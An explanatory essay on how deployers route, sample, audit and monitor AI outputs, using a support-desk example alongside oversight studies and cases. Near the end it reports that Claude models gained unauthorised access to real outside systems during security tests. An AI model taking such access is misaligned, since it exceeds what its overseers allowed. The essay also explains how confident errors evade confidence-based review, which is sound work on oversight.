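Governments sort their own uses of AI in a similar way. *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, from the UK government's digital office (CDDO), has four risk tiers, which determine how thoroughly a public body tests a system and how senior an official must approve it. Low-stakes summaries are in the lowest tier, meeting summaries that affect decisions are one tier up, and systems that help decide who is eligible for a benefit are in the third tier. So the same summariser can need different checks depending on who acts on the summary.

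Mandatory review shouldn't depend on the model's confidence, because a model that has no record of the heater recall may still be confident that the heater is safe. The desk can instead send every reply on a listed subject to a person. The software that recognises the subject will miss some, but the desk can reduce the misses by including borderline replies. In the earlier example, a safety reply carried an expected loss of $100, so reading one saves an average of $30 even if reviewers catch only 30% of errors. At $1 a reading, reviewing borderline replies pays for itself if more than one in 30 of them is about safety.

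The list of outputs that a person still checks can usually be short. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled, but only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, so most of those involving people must have been reversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

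### Ranking the rest

For everything else, a person should read a reply if the expected saving is greater than the cost of reading it. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies this idea to content moderation by weighing the cost of an undetected error against the cost of a review. It assumes that reviewers catch every error sent to them. If that were true and repairs cost nothing, the desk would send a person any reply with more than a 5% chance of being wrong ($1 ÷ $20). Including repairs and missed errors raises the threshold to the desk's break-even rate, which is 7.9% or 18.5% depending on how many errors reviewers catch.

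*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that outputs should be ranked for checking by review value, which depends on the risk of an error but also on whether the reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. A less risky reply can therefore be more worth checking. Suppose one reply has a 40% chance of giving the wrong location for a parcel, but reviewers can't see the courier's records and would catch only 5% of such errors. Checking it saves 36 cents on average. Another reply has a 15% chance of misstating the returns policy, which reviewers have in front of them, and checking it saves $1.89 on average. In the paper's test, with enough reviewers to check 20% of answers, ranking by risk and ranking by review value were nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another such measure, under the paper's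 assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

The chance of an error can be estimated from a classifier's score, the model's stated confidence, or reviewers' decisions in similar cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) uses past decisions. The task is to assign each of a patient's treatments to the first, second, or a later course of therapy. The software looks up how physicians judged comparable patients and sends a physician the cases with the least support from those judgments. In a simulation, this method needed 28% less review than sorting by the model's confidence, and 46% less than picking cases at random, to bring the remaining errors down to 5%. Those figures imply that sorting by confidence needed only about a quarter less review than random picking.

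A support desk could do the same with its records of which replies reviewers changed. But if reviewers miss 70% of errors, a type of question can look safe because they didn't notice the mistakes in the replies to it.

### Staffing the queue

The table compares reading everything with reading only the flagged replies, at both of the catch rates used earlier.

| | All replies, 70% caught | Flagged replies, 70% caught | All replies, 30% caught | Flagged replies, 30% caught |
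|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading | 33,300 | 1,500 | 33,300 | 1,500 |
| Errors stopped | 14,000 | 11,200 | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Saved per dollar of review | 25 cents | $4.44 | 11 cents | $1.90 |

Reading only the flagged replies stops 80% as many errors as reading every reply, and takes less than 5% of the hours. This is worthwhile even with weak reviewers. Reviewers may also do somewhat better than the table suggests, because about one in three flagged replies is wrong, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

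If the $2 repair takes someone four minutes, repairing 11,200 replies adds another 750 hours to the reading time. The safety replies add about 320 hours, excluding the few the classifier has already flagged. The total is roughly 2,600 hours a month, or 15 or 16 full-time staff, compared with 200 staff for full review.

That is enough people for an average hour but not a busy one. If flags arrive at a steady average rate day and night, there are about 63 an hour. Three reviewers who do nothing but read can handle 90 an hour, and by the standard queueing formula a reply waits about a minute. During a sale, flags might double to 126 an hour. The queue then grows by 36 replies an hour, reaching 108 after three hours. By Little's law, which divides the queue by the rate at which reviewers clear it, the wait is then 72 minutes. Customers in a chat will have left by then, though those who emailed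 may not notice the delay.

The desk should decide beforehand what to do when the queue gets too long. It can bring in more reviewers, put chats ahead of emails, or release the least valuable flags unread and record that it did so. Otherwise reviewers will probably respond by reading faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. The queue might be short because the desk has enough reviewers or because they have stopped reading.

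### How much reading stated confidence saves

Ahuja measured how much output a person still has to read when the tool gives them a way to choose which items to check. The test covered six kinds of financial paperwork, four models and three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations and 5,093 scored items. In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the cited set-up, it also had to give a source passage and a confidence for each item, and decline when the document had no answer. In the self-checking set-up, it did all of this, then reread its work against the source and corrected it. A reviewer read the items with the lowest confidence first, aiming to leave no more than 1% of items wrong.

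| Set-up | Accuracy before review | Share a person must read | Configurations that kept to the 1% limit | Model's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cited | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain tool was at least as accurate as the others. Its output included nothing to sort by, so a person had to read all of it, which is also why the tool never exceeded the limit. Asking for sources and confidence halved how much a person had to read but did not improve the answers.

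The cited set-up broke the 1% limit in three configurations and the self-checking one in four, so the counts don't really support Ahuja's description of self-checking as the only set-up that failed to hold the limit. A deployer for whom 1% is a firm limit should worry about both. Self-checking reduced reading by a further five percentage points but nearly doubled the model's time, so it seems worth having mainly where reviewers cost a lot and nobody is waiting for the output.

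These shares are averages over very different tasks. The models made no errors when copying fixed fields out of documents but got only 80% right when checking whether account balances added up, so the amount of review needed probably varies just as much.

For summaries, the models' confidence was barely better than chance (0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), so sorting by it would save almost no reading. A deployer that can't read every summary would do better to choose them by how they will be used, and check those that guide medical or financial decisions.

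### Setting a threshold and testing it on new cases

A threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than it will in service. Suppose the desk wants at most 1% of unread replies to be wrong, and tests a threshold that leaves 200 replies unread. If the true error rate among such replies is 2%, the test still has a 24% chance of finding two errors or fewer, which would meet the target. A desk that tries many thresholds and keeps the one that meets the target with the least reading is quite likely to pick one that met it by chance.

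The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of judged cases, fix it, and then measure it on another. When Ahuja chose thresholds already knowing where the errors were, the cited set-up seemed to need a person to read 40% of items. Thresholds chosen on half the cases and applied to the other half needed 49%. (Ahuja's headline figure, that hindsight understates review 2.7 times, matches the plain set-up, which stated no confidence at all.)

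Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran a stricter test with 16 AI agents. The agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each agent on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. They calculated the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together as:

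share released × accuracy of released answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

A threshold passed only if the new cases showed with 95% confidence that it met the target. Over a range of targets, 46% of thresholds passed when the researchers chose them to barely meet the target, and 95% passed when they aimed five percentage points higher. However, a stricter threshold sends more cases to people.

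Two agents of nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of answers right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, and no threshold short of reviewing everything was good enough.

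Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed cases come out right 90% of the time. At the example desk, 89% of flagged replies would be right after review if reviewers catch 70% of errors, but only 75% if they catch 30%. The assumption matters a lot for some agents. GPT-5.6 Luna needed reviewed cases to be right 89% of the time to meet the 76% target, while Sonnet 5 would still have met it at 68%. The assumption also meant that no policy in the study could exceed 90%, and at a target of 85% every agent needed people to review more than nine cases in ten.

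A deployer also has to repeat the test when it changes the prompt. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight versions of the set-up, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. All eight agreed with human labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But sending a person every answer that scored below 0.99 would mean checking 0.9% of answers in one version and 41.0% in another.

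With the standard prompt, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and the remaining answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the prompt asked the model to reason first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy barely changed. Yorke's software may have read that score before the model had reached its answer, so the cause could be a software fault rather than overconfidence. A public body could make the same mistake, and might welcome having fewer answers to check.

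### Errors made with confidence

Routing by confidence sends people only the answers that look doubtful, so nobody checks a wrong answer that looks certain. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small models on questions about company accounts. Each model then gave eight more answers to every question it had got wrong and to a random sample of those it had got right. On the harder set of questions, when all eight repeats agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, after adjustment for the sampling.

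Wang then supposed that reviewers could read 20% of answers. Ranking answers by the model's own judgement of whether they were right caught 32% to 37% of all errors, but only 7% to 23% of the confident ones. Picking answers at random would have caught about 20% of either kind, so for the model at 7%, ranking was much worse than random picking at finding confident errors.

Probes of the models' internal states caught 26% to 40% of the confident errors. They worked poorly when Wang trained them on one set of questions and used them on another, so a deployer would have to train a separate probe for each task. Wang did not test large models, which may well make fewer such errors.

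Comparing several answers has the same weakness. In Yorke's study, there were 191 questions on which all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a rule that sent a person only the questions on which the versions disagreed would have skipped all 191. At the example desk, the classifier passes 4,000 wrong replies a month, and the desk will learn how many only if someone also reads a random sample of unflagged replies.

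### When the budget sets the threshold

A manager can also raise a threshold until there are only as many flags as the staff can check. U.S. Bank did this with its software for detecting money laundering, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a penalty notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. From at least 2009, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. In 2012 it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

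The bank could see the problem by sampling transactions just below its alert thresholds. Over the year to November 2011, an average of half the transactions its staff reviewed led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling instead. It also left many alerts unread. A 2013 review of wire transfers found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, of whom the bank had reviewed fewer than 100.

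U.S. Bank later filed more than 2,000 overdue reports on transactions worth over $700 million. Penalties against the bank and its parent for the alert caps and other failings came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. Regulators had already acted against Wachovia in 2010 for capping alerts, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

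A shop has no comparable duty to investigate, but it can sample in the same way. If 20% of the replies just below its cut-off are wrong, they are worth reading even with reviewers who catch only 30% of errors, so the cut-off is too high. A manager who can't pay for more reading can at least record what the shortfall costs. Suppose the desk can afford to read only 30,000 of its 45,400 flags, and 20% of the other 15,400 are wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, leaving those flags unread saves $15,400 in wages but loses about $39,000 to errors that review would have stopped.

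### Sending fewer outputs

A deployer whose reviewers can't keep up can also reduce the number of outputs. This makes sense for outputs that are worth sending only if somebody has read them. Suppose the shop's model writes price quotations for business customers. Each quotation earns $5 on average, 2% are wrong, and a wrong one costs $500. A quotation that nobody reads loses $5 on average, because errors cost an average of $10 per quotation. If a $1 review catches 70% of errors, the quotation earns about 97 cents. The shop should then send only as many quotations as its reviewers can read. If review catches only 30% of errors, each quotation loses about $3 even with review, and the shop should stop using the model to write them.

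Limits work less well for ordinary support replies, because customers decide how many questions to ask. The shop can have its staff answer some questions instead, but that costs $5 a contact, far more than reading a draft.

Naito proposes limits for institutions that have to review whatever people submit, such as patent offices. The institution caps its reviewers' total hours, say at 100 a week, so they finish fewer submissions in a week when the submissions are long. This protects the quality of review but not the waiting time. If incoming work exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows without limit, so the institution also has to restrict submissions. In 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

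People adapt to limits on whatever an institution counts. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. If the shop limited only the number of automatic emails, its marketing team might put three offers in each one. A cap on reviewing hours is harder to get around, because an email with three offers takes longer to check.

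An organisation that controls its own volume can impose a limit much more easily. The shop can set its software to stop writing quotations whenever more than a day's worth is waiting for review and start again when the reviewers have caught up.

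## Auditing a sample of outputs

The example desk's classifier passes 954,600 replies a month, and about 4,000 of them are wrong. The desk can estimate the total number of errors with a sampling audit, in which people read a small random sample of all replies, flagged or not.

### The procedure

The desk starts by writing down what counts as an error, which includes a wrong return window but not a clumsy sentence. The definition has to match the cost per error used in the break-even rule. If auditors count every reply they would have worded differently, the error rate goes up, but the average error no longer costs $20.

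Software then draws replies at random from the log of everything the desk sent. Checking only the replies that drew complaints, or only the low-confidence ones, can't replace this step because either approach would miss many errors.

Two auditors read each reply separately, with the order and the policy open. Neither sees the other's verdict, the classifier's flag or the model's confidence, since an auditor who knows that software has passed a reply will probably check it less carefully. If they disagree, a third person decides. Meta's *Prevalence* describes a similar arrangement for measuring how much forbidden content its users see.

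The third person should check the objection against the policy rather than just vote. Suppose each auditor independently catches 70% of errors. A majority vote of three would catch 78%. If the third person instead judges every objection correctly, the desk catches any error that either of the first two auditors noticed, which is 91% of errors.

The desk then divides the number of errors by the number of replies read, calculates a margin of error, and acts on a rule it set before the audit. The rule might be to bring back full review for any subject whose error rate is clearly above break-even. The desk sets the rule in advance because managers who have seen a bad result can usually find a reason to discount it.

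### How many replies to read

For a random sample of n replies with an error rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a sample of 1,000 replies with an error rate of 2%, the margin of error is 0.9 percentage points, so the desk's true error rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. Reading the sample costs $1,000, at $1 a reply. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of replies, so it would be the same if the desk sent ten million replies a month. Halving the margin takes four times as many readings.

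| Replies read | Cost | Margin around a 2% error rate | Chance of drawing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 0.9 points | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | $3,000 | 0.5 points | 26% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 0.3 points | 63% |
| 30,000 | $30,000 | 0.2 points | 95% |

An audit that measures ordinary errors well can easily miss rare ones. About 100 replies a month contain the rare harm, but a sample of 1,000 replies has only a 9.5% chance of including any of them.

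The right sample size depends on the decision. To decide whether full review is worth its cost, the desk only needs to know whether its error rate is above 7.9%. If auditors read 100 replies and find two errors, the true rate is probably below about 7%, so a $100 audit may be enough. Measuring the 4,000 errors that the classifier misses is much harder. A sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain about four of them, and the estimate could easily be off by nearly 4,000 in either direction.

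Auditors need more than the two minutes per reply that $1 buys, because readers who catch only 30% of errors would greatly underestimate the error rate. Under the detection curve used earlier, an auditor who spends 6.8 minutes on each reply catches 70% of errors. If two auditors each spend that long, auditing 1,000 replies costs about $7,000, including the third readings, which is less than 1% of the cost of full review.

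### When the desk can stop reviewing

Suppose auditors read n replies and find no errors. If the true error rate were q, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)^n. Once that chance falls to 5%, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. This takes about 3/q replies with no errors, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact upper limit on the rate of a harm, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers it. The paper warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. In its example, seven patients take a cancer drug with an added treatment and none loses any hearing, which shows with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

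Lijo applies the same arithmetic to AI drafts. In the example where checking is worth its cost only above an error rate of 0.85%, a worker needs 352 clean drafts before it is safe to stop checking. The support desk's break-even rate is 7.9%, so it needs only 37. But a desk with a 2% error rate has less than an even chance of getting 37 clean replies in a row. It could instead plan a larger audit that allows one error in 60 replies, or two in 80.

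Proving that the error rate is below break-even costs about three times the average amount a review saves when a reply is wrong, so the cost rises with the harm. For the desk's ordinary errors, it is 3 × 0.70 × $18, or about $38. For the $5 million heater error, it is $10.5 million. At $1 a reading, the desk would have to read 10.5 million replies without finding an error. With 10,000 product safety questions a month, collecting that many would take about 87 years. The desk can therefore quickly justify withdrawing review from delivery questions but not, with any practical audit, from product safety questions.

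The desk should also fix the size of the audit in advance. If it checks the result after every reply and stops as soon as the numbers look good, it will pass bad systems too often. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method that allows continuous checking by combining ratings from several models with human audits of randomly chosen outputs. The stated confidence held up in tests even when the models were biased, made the same mistakes, or all failed on the same 8% of cases, because the guarantee rests on the random human audits. Better models only reduce the number of audits needed.

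Factories have long had rules for moving between full inspection and sampling. The US Department of Defense (1996) included one in *MIL-STD-1916*, its standard for accepting manufactured goods. Inspectors start by checking every unit. After a set number of units in a row pass, they check only a fraction, and they return to full inspection as soon as they find a fault. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* keeps these plans in use.

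The idea goes back to a plan that Harold Dodge published in 1943. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan and its later versions. If inspectors check a fraction f of units and a fraction p are faulty, sampling lasts for 1/(f × p) units on average. A support desk that audits one reply in 1,000 and has a 2% error rate would sample for 50,000 replies, or about a day and a half. It would then read every reply until it had 37 clean ones in a row, which takes 56 readings on average. At a 10% error rate, this would take about 480 readings, so an unusually long spell of full review suggests a high error rate.

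According to Hryniewicz, the plan's weakest point is that it returns to full inspection after a single fault, because frequent switching disrupts the work. A 1951 version returns to full inspection only if inspectors find another fault soon after the first. That version would suit a language model better, since a model normally makes some errors.

### Why an update restarts the count

Clean audits are evidence only about the system that wrote the audited replies. *MIL-STD-1916* allows sampling only while all units have the same configuration and production is stable. If the desk switches to a new model, the 37 clean replies from the old one are not evidence about the new one.

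A new model can be more accurate on average and still get wrong what the old one got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates to small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

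Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal, such as the new model's confidence, to predict which answers an update would break. No signal worked best for every task and every update. A desk therefore can't safely limit its new audit to the replies that seem likely to have changed. Larger models may well break fewer answers, but the desk would need an audit to confirm this.

Changes outside the model can have the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release.

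Vendors may also change a model without telling their customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed one test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed the model, but a single failure is weak evidence of that because a model can give different answers to the same request. Still, a desk that rents its model should keep a small random audit running even when it has changed nothing itself.

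The desk can restart the count only for the subjects a change affects. A new returns policy restarts it for returns questions, while a new model restarts it for every subject. A restart takes 60 to 80 short readings per subject, which is little enough work to do every time, except for subjects like product safety, where the desk never had enough clean replies to stop reviewing.

### How long a new fault goes unnoticed

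On 5 August 2025, a routing error began to affect about 0.8% of requests to one of Anthropic's models. Users complained within days, but the company couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late August. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic admits that its own evaluations didn't capture the problem.

Suppose a similar fault makes an extra 0.8% of the support desk's replies wrong, and the desk audits 1,000 replies a month. Dodge's plan includes a formula for the chance that an audit misses a fault entirely, (1 − f × p)^N, where f is the share of replies audited, p is the share the fault makes wrong, and N is the number of replies since the fault began. With f at 0.001 and p at 0.008, the chance falls to 5% after about 375,000 replies, or 11 days.

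To notice a new fault, the desk has to see that the error rate has risen. Drawing one faulty reply isn't enough, because 2% of replies were already wrong. The table shows how long it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Audited replies needed | Time at 1,000 audits a month | Extra wrong replies by then | Cost at $20 each |
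|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 1.3 days | 3,500 | $69,000 |
| 4% | 480 | 14 days | 9,700 | $193,000 |
| 2.8% | 2,700 | 80 days | 21,000 | $427,000 |

Small faults cause more wrong replies before the audit detects them than large ones do. If a fault causes wrong replies half as often, the audit takes roughly four times as long to detect it, so the total number of wrong replies about doubles.

With 10,000 audits a month, the desk would notice the smallest fault in the table after 8 days instead of 80. Noticing it earlier would save about $384,000 per fault, and the extra audits would cost $9,000 a month, so they would pay for themselves if such faults appear more than once every three and a half years. The saving would be smaller if the desk learned of the fault sooner through complaints.

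Breaking the results down by subject can help even more. Suppose the fault affects only returns questions, which are 5% of the total. The error rate for those questions rises from 2% to 18%, and auditing 16 returns replies is enough to detect the rise. A desk that audits 50 returns replies a month would take about ten days to do that. But a desk that watches twenty subjects separately will get more false alarms, so it should confirm a suspicious result by reading a few dozen more replies before acting.

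### How Pinterest samples rare violations

When errors are rare, most of the effort of reviewing a random sample goes to outputs that have none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, deals with this. The company measures prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. Its system has run every day for over a year.

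The system draws posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, so it picks popular and suspicious posts more often. It adds a small constant to the score to give every post some chance of selection, and it assigns a typical score to posts that lack one.

Violations are far more common in this sample than on the platform, so the system corrects for this by dividing each post's contribution by the probability that the post was selected.

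| | Low-risk posts | High-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Risk score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Views × score | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Posts sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each sampled post | 9 | 1 |

Without weights, the estimated prevalence is 2.55% (51 of 2,000). The correct, weighted estimate is (1 × 9 + 50 × 1) ÷ (1,000 × 9 + 1,000 × 1), or 0.59%. A random sample of 2,000 views would have contained only about 12 violations, so its estimate would have been less precise.

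The estimate stays accurate on average even if the risk scores are poor, but it becomes less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3% of its value, but the margin of error grew by 63%. Relying too heavily on the scores also widens the margin. In the same simulated population, raising the scores to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few low-risk posts with very large weights dominated the result. In production, the scores increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

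A language model then labels the sampled posts, following a written policy that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure, the model's labels have to be close enough to expert labels and to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. People keep checking a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues, who all work at Pinterest, report that the method costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling and takes about a fifteenth of the time. They don't publish the prevalence figures.

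With 50,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a 6% relative change in a policy area's prevalence from one week to the next. At the support desk, that would be a change from 2% to 2.12%. Beyond a certain point, more labels don't help, because much of the daily variation comes from unclear policies and changes in what people post.

### Correcting for wrong labels

When violations are rare, even a very accurate labelling model can badly overstate how common they are. Suppose 0.1% of a million views break a rule, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable views as violations. It finds 900 of the 1,000 real violations and adds 999 false ones from the 999,000 acceptable views. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure.

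If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the distortion:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same correction for AI graders and adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates.

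The desk could apply the formula to its classifier, which flags 4.54% of replies, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of sound replies. This gives (4.54% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or 2%, which is the true error rate. But if the desk believed the false-positive rate was 2%, it would estimate an error rate of 3.3%, and if it believed 4%, it would estimate 0.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can greatly amplify such mistakes when a grader is poor at telling good outputs from bad. Pinterest normally publishes uncorrected figures, but applies the formula when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the labelling error could be mistaken for a real change.

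People have to measure the grader's error rates, and this can take more human work than a direct audit. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade each other's answers to exam questions. Using a model as grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the 56 pairs, and in none on a second exam that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct auditing because it accepted too many wrong answers. By the same formula, the desk would need about 2,600 human-checked replies to learn as much from its classifier as from a direct audit of 1,000.

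The classifier is more useful as an addition to human ratings than as a replacement. In Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a model rates every output and people rate a random sample. The method estimates the average human rating across all outputs by taking the model's average rating and adding the average difference (human minus model) in the sample. If the model's ratings explain a share R² of the variation in human ratings, the number of human ratings needed can fall by at most that share. In Kim's example, R² is 0.7, and 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 model ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone.

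For the desk's classifier, R² is only about 0.27, so the desk would need 730 readings instead of 1,000. That saves $270, which may not cover the setup cost. A platform that needs tens of thousands of labels a day could save much more.

### Dividing an audit among groups

The desk can save more by reading a larger share of the replies that the classifier flagged. About 35% of flagged replies are wrong, compared with 0.4% of unflagged ones, so reading a flagged reply removes more uncertainty. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best sample size for each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For the desk, this means taking 26% of the audit from flagged replies, although they are less than 5% of the total. If the desk then weights each group's error rate by its share of all replies, 355 readings give as precise an estimate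 as 1,000 drawn at random.

Outputs can also be grouped by the model's stated confidence, even if it is badly miscalibrated, because confidence is used only to sort the outputs and the error rate is still measured from human labels. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's exam answers. When they divided 200 labels in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. Dividing the labels equally among the groups raised it to 4.56, because too many labels went to small groups and too few to large ones. Neyman's rule gave 2.41, hardly better than the proportional split.

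*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) extends Neyman's rule to groups that differ in importance and in the cost of a label. The number of labels grows with the square root of importance, so a group four times as important gets twice as many, other things being equal. The method estimates how uncertain each group is as labels come in. It needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split in synthetic tests, but at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey. Kim similarly calculates savings of up to 13% when a model judges one group much better than another, and about 2% when the difference is moderate. Most desks can use a simple split unless their groups differ as much as flagged and unflagged replies do.

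A precise overall error rate also doesn't give a precise rate for each group. To estimate the rate for each of twenty subjects to within 0.9 points, the desk needs about 20,000 readings.

### Measuring what gets through and what gets blocked

Meta audits its moderation partly by measuring prevalence, which is how often people see forbidden content on Facebook and Instagram. Staff sample views and label the posts that people saw. For some types of violation, they sample more heavily where it is more likely, such as in groups rather than in the main feed. Meta publishes the result as a range, and its explanatory example is 18 to 20 views of forbidden nudity per 10,000 views. The measure covers the parts of the platforms that account for over 90% of views and excludes private messages.

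For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. Its example for terrorist propaganda is 0.04%, or no more than 4 views in 10,000. By the rule of three, a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give the same limit. A small change in such a limit may therefore be due to sampling rather than a change in how common violations are on the platform.

Prevalence doesn't count posts that Meta removed by mistake. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company also measures enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, by sampling removed posts and labelling them again. A platform could lower its prevalence by removing anything remotely suspicious, but its precision would fall.

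The support desk can use the same two samples to calculate its classifier's catch rate. In the sample of flagged replies, 35% are wrong, which means about 16,000 errors among all 45,400 flagged replies. In the sample of unflagged replies, 0.4% are wrong, which means about 4,000 errors among the other 954,600. The classifier therefore catches 16,000 of 20,000 errors, or 80%. Meta's published figures can't be combined this way because prevalence is measured in views and precision in posts.

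### Errors outside the sample

An audit of 1,000 replies contains about 20 of the desk's 20,000 monthly errors. Even if auditors correct all 20 before the replies go out, the desk saves only $360, and 19,980 errors remain. The audit reduces the remaining errors only if somebody uses its results to change the system or bring back review.

The desk can sometimes use one error to find others. If an auditor finds a reply that quotes last year's returns policy, software can search the log for the same wording, and the shop can write to everyone who received it. For critical faults, *MIL-STD-1916* requires inspectors to go back over everything produced since the last good unit they found. A desk that audits one reply in 1,000 would typically have to reread about 1,000 replies after finding a dangerous one, which costs about as much as the monthly audit. Working back from a known error doesn't help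 with one-off mistakes. If the model misread a single customer's order and the reply wasn't in the sample, the shop will learn of the error only if that customer complains.

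## Monitoring released outputs with other models

When the example desk audits 1,000 replies a month, nobody reads the other 999,000. Another model can read all of them after they are sent. This automated monitor runs too late to prevent an error, but it can find one in time for the shop to write to the customer, and it can detect a new fault within hours.

### From a conversation to a total

When a chat about the boots ends, software gives a second model, the grader, the whole conversation, the customer's order, the returns policy in force that day and a written standard made up of narrow yes-or-no questions. Did the reply give the same return window as the policy? Did it promise anything the policy doesn't allow? Did it answer what the customer asked? The grader answers each question and quotes the line it relied on. Software stores the answers with the chat's subject, the model version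 and the version of the shop's instructions, so a manager can see, for example, that wrong return windows became more common the day after somebody edited the instructions.

A model that monitors released outputs can use information that a check before release lacks. In customer support, for example, it can read the customer's next message, which may mention that a refund never arrived. It can also count the system's actions across many conversations, and so detect ten $40 refunds to the same account in one day, each of which would look normal alone. Because nobody is waiting for the result, the monitor can be a slower and more accurate model.

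If grading costs a cent a reply, the desk pays $10,000 a month (an illustrative figure), a hundredth of the cost of full human review. A cheap filter can reduce the amount a grader has to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that the company used after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Software searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million records that had them, just under 2%. A support desk would save less this way, because no simple text search can pick out a wrong return window.

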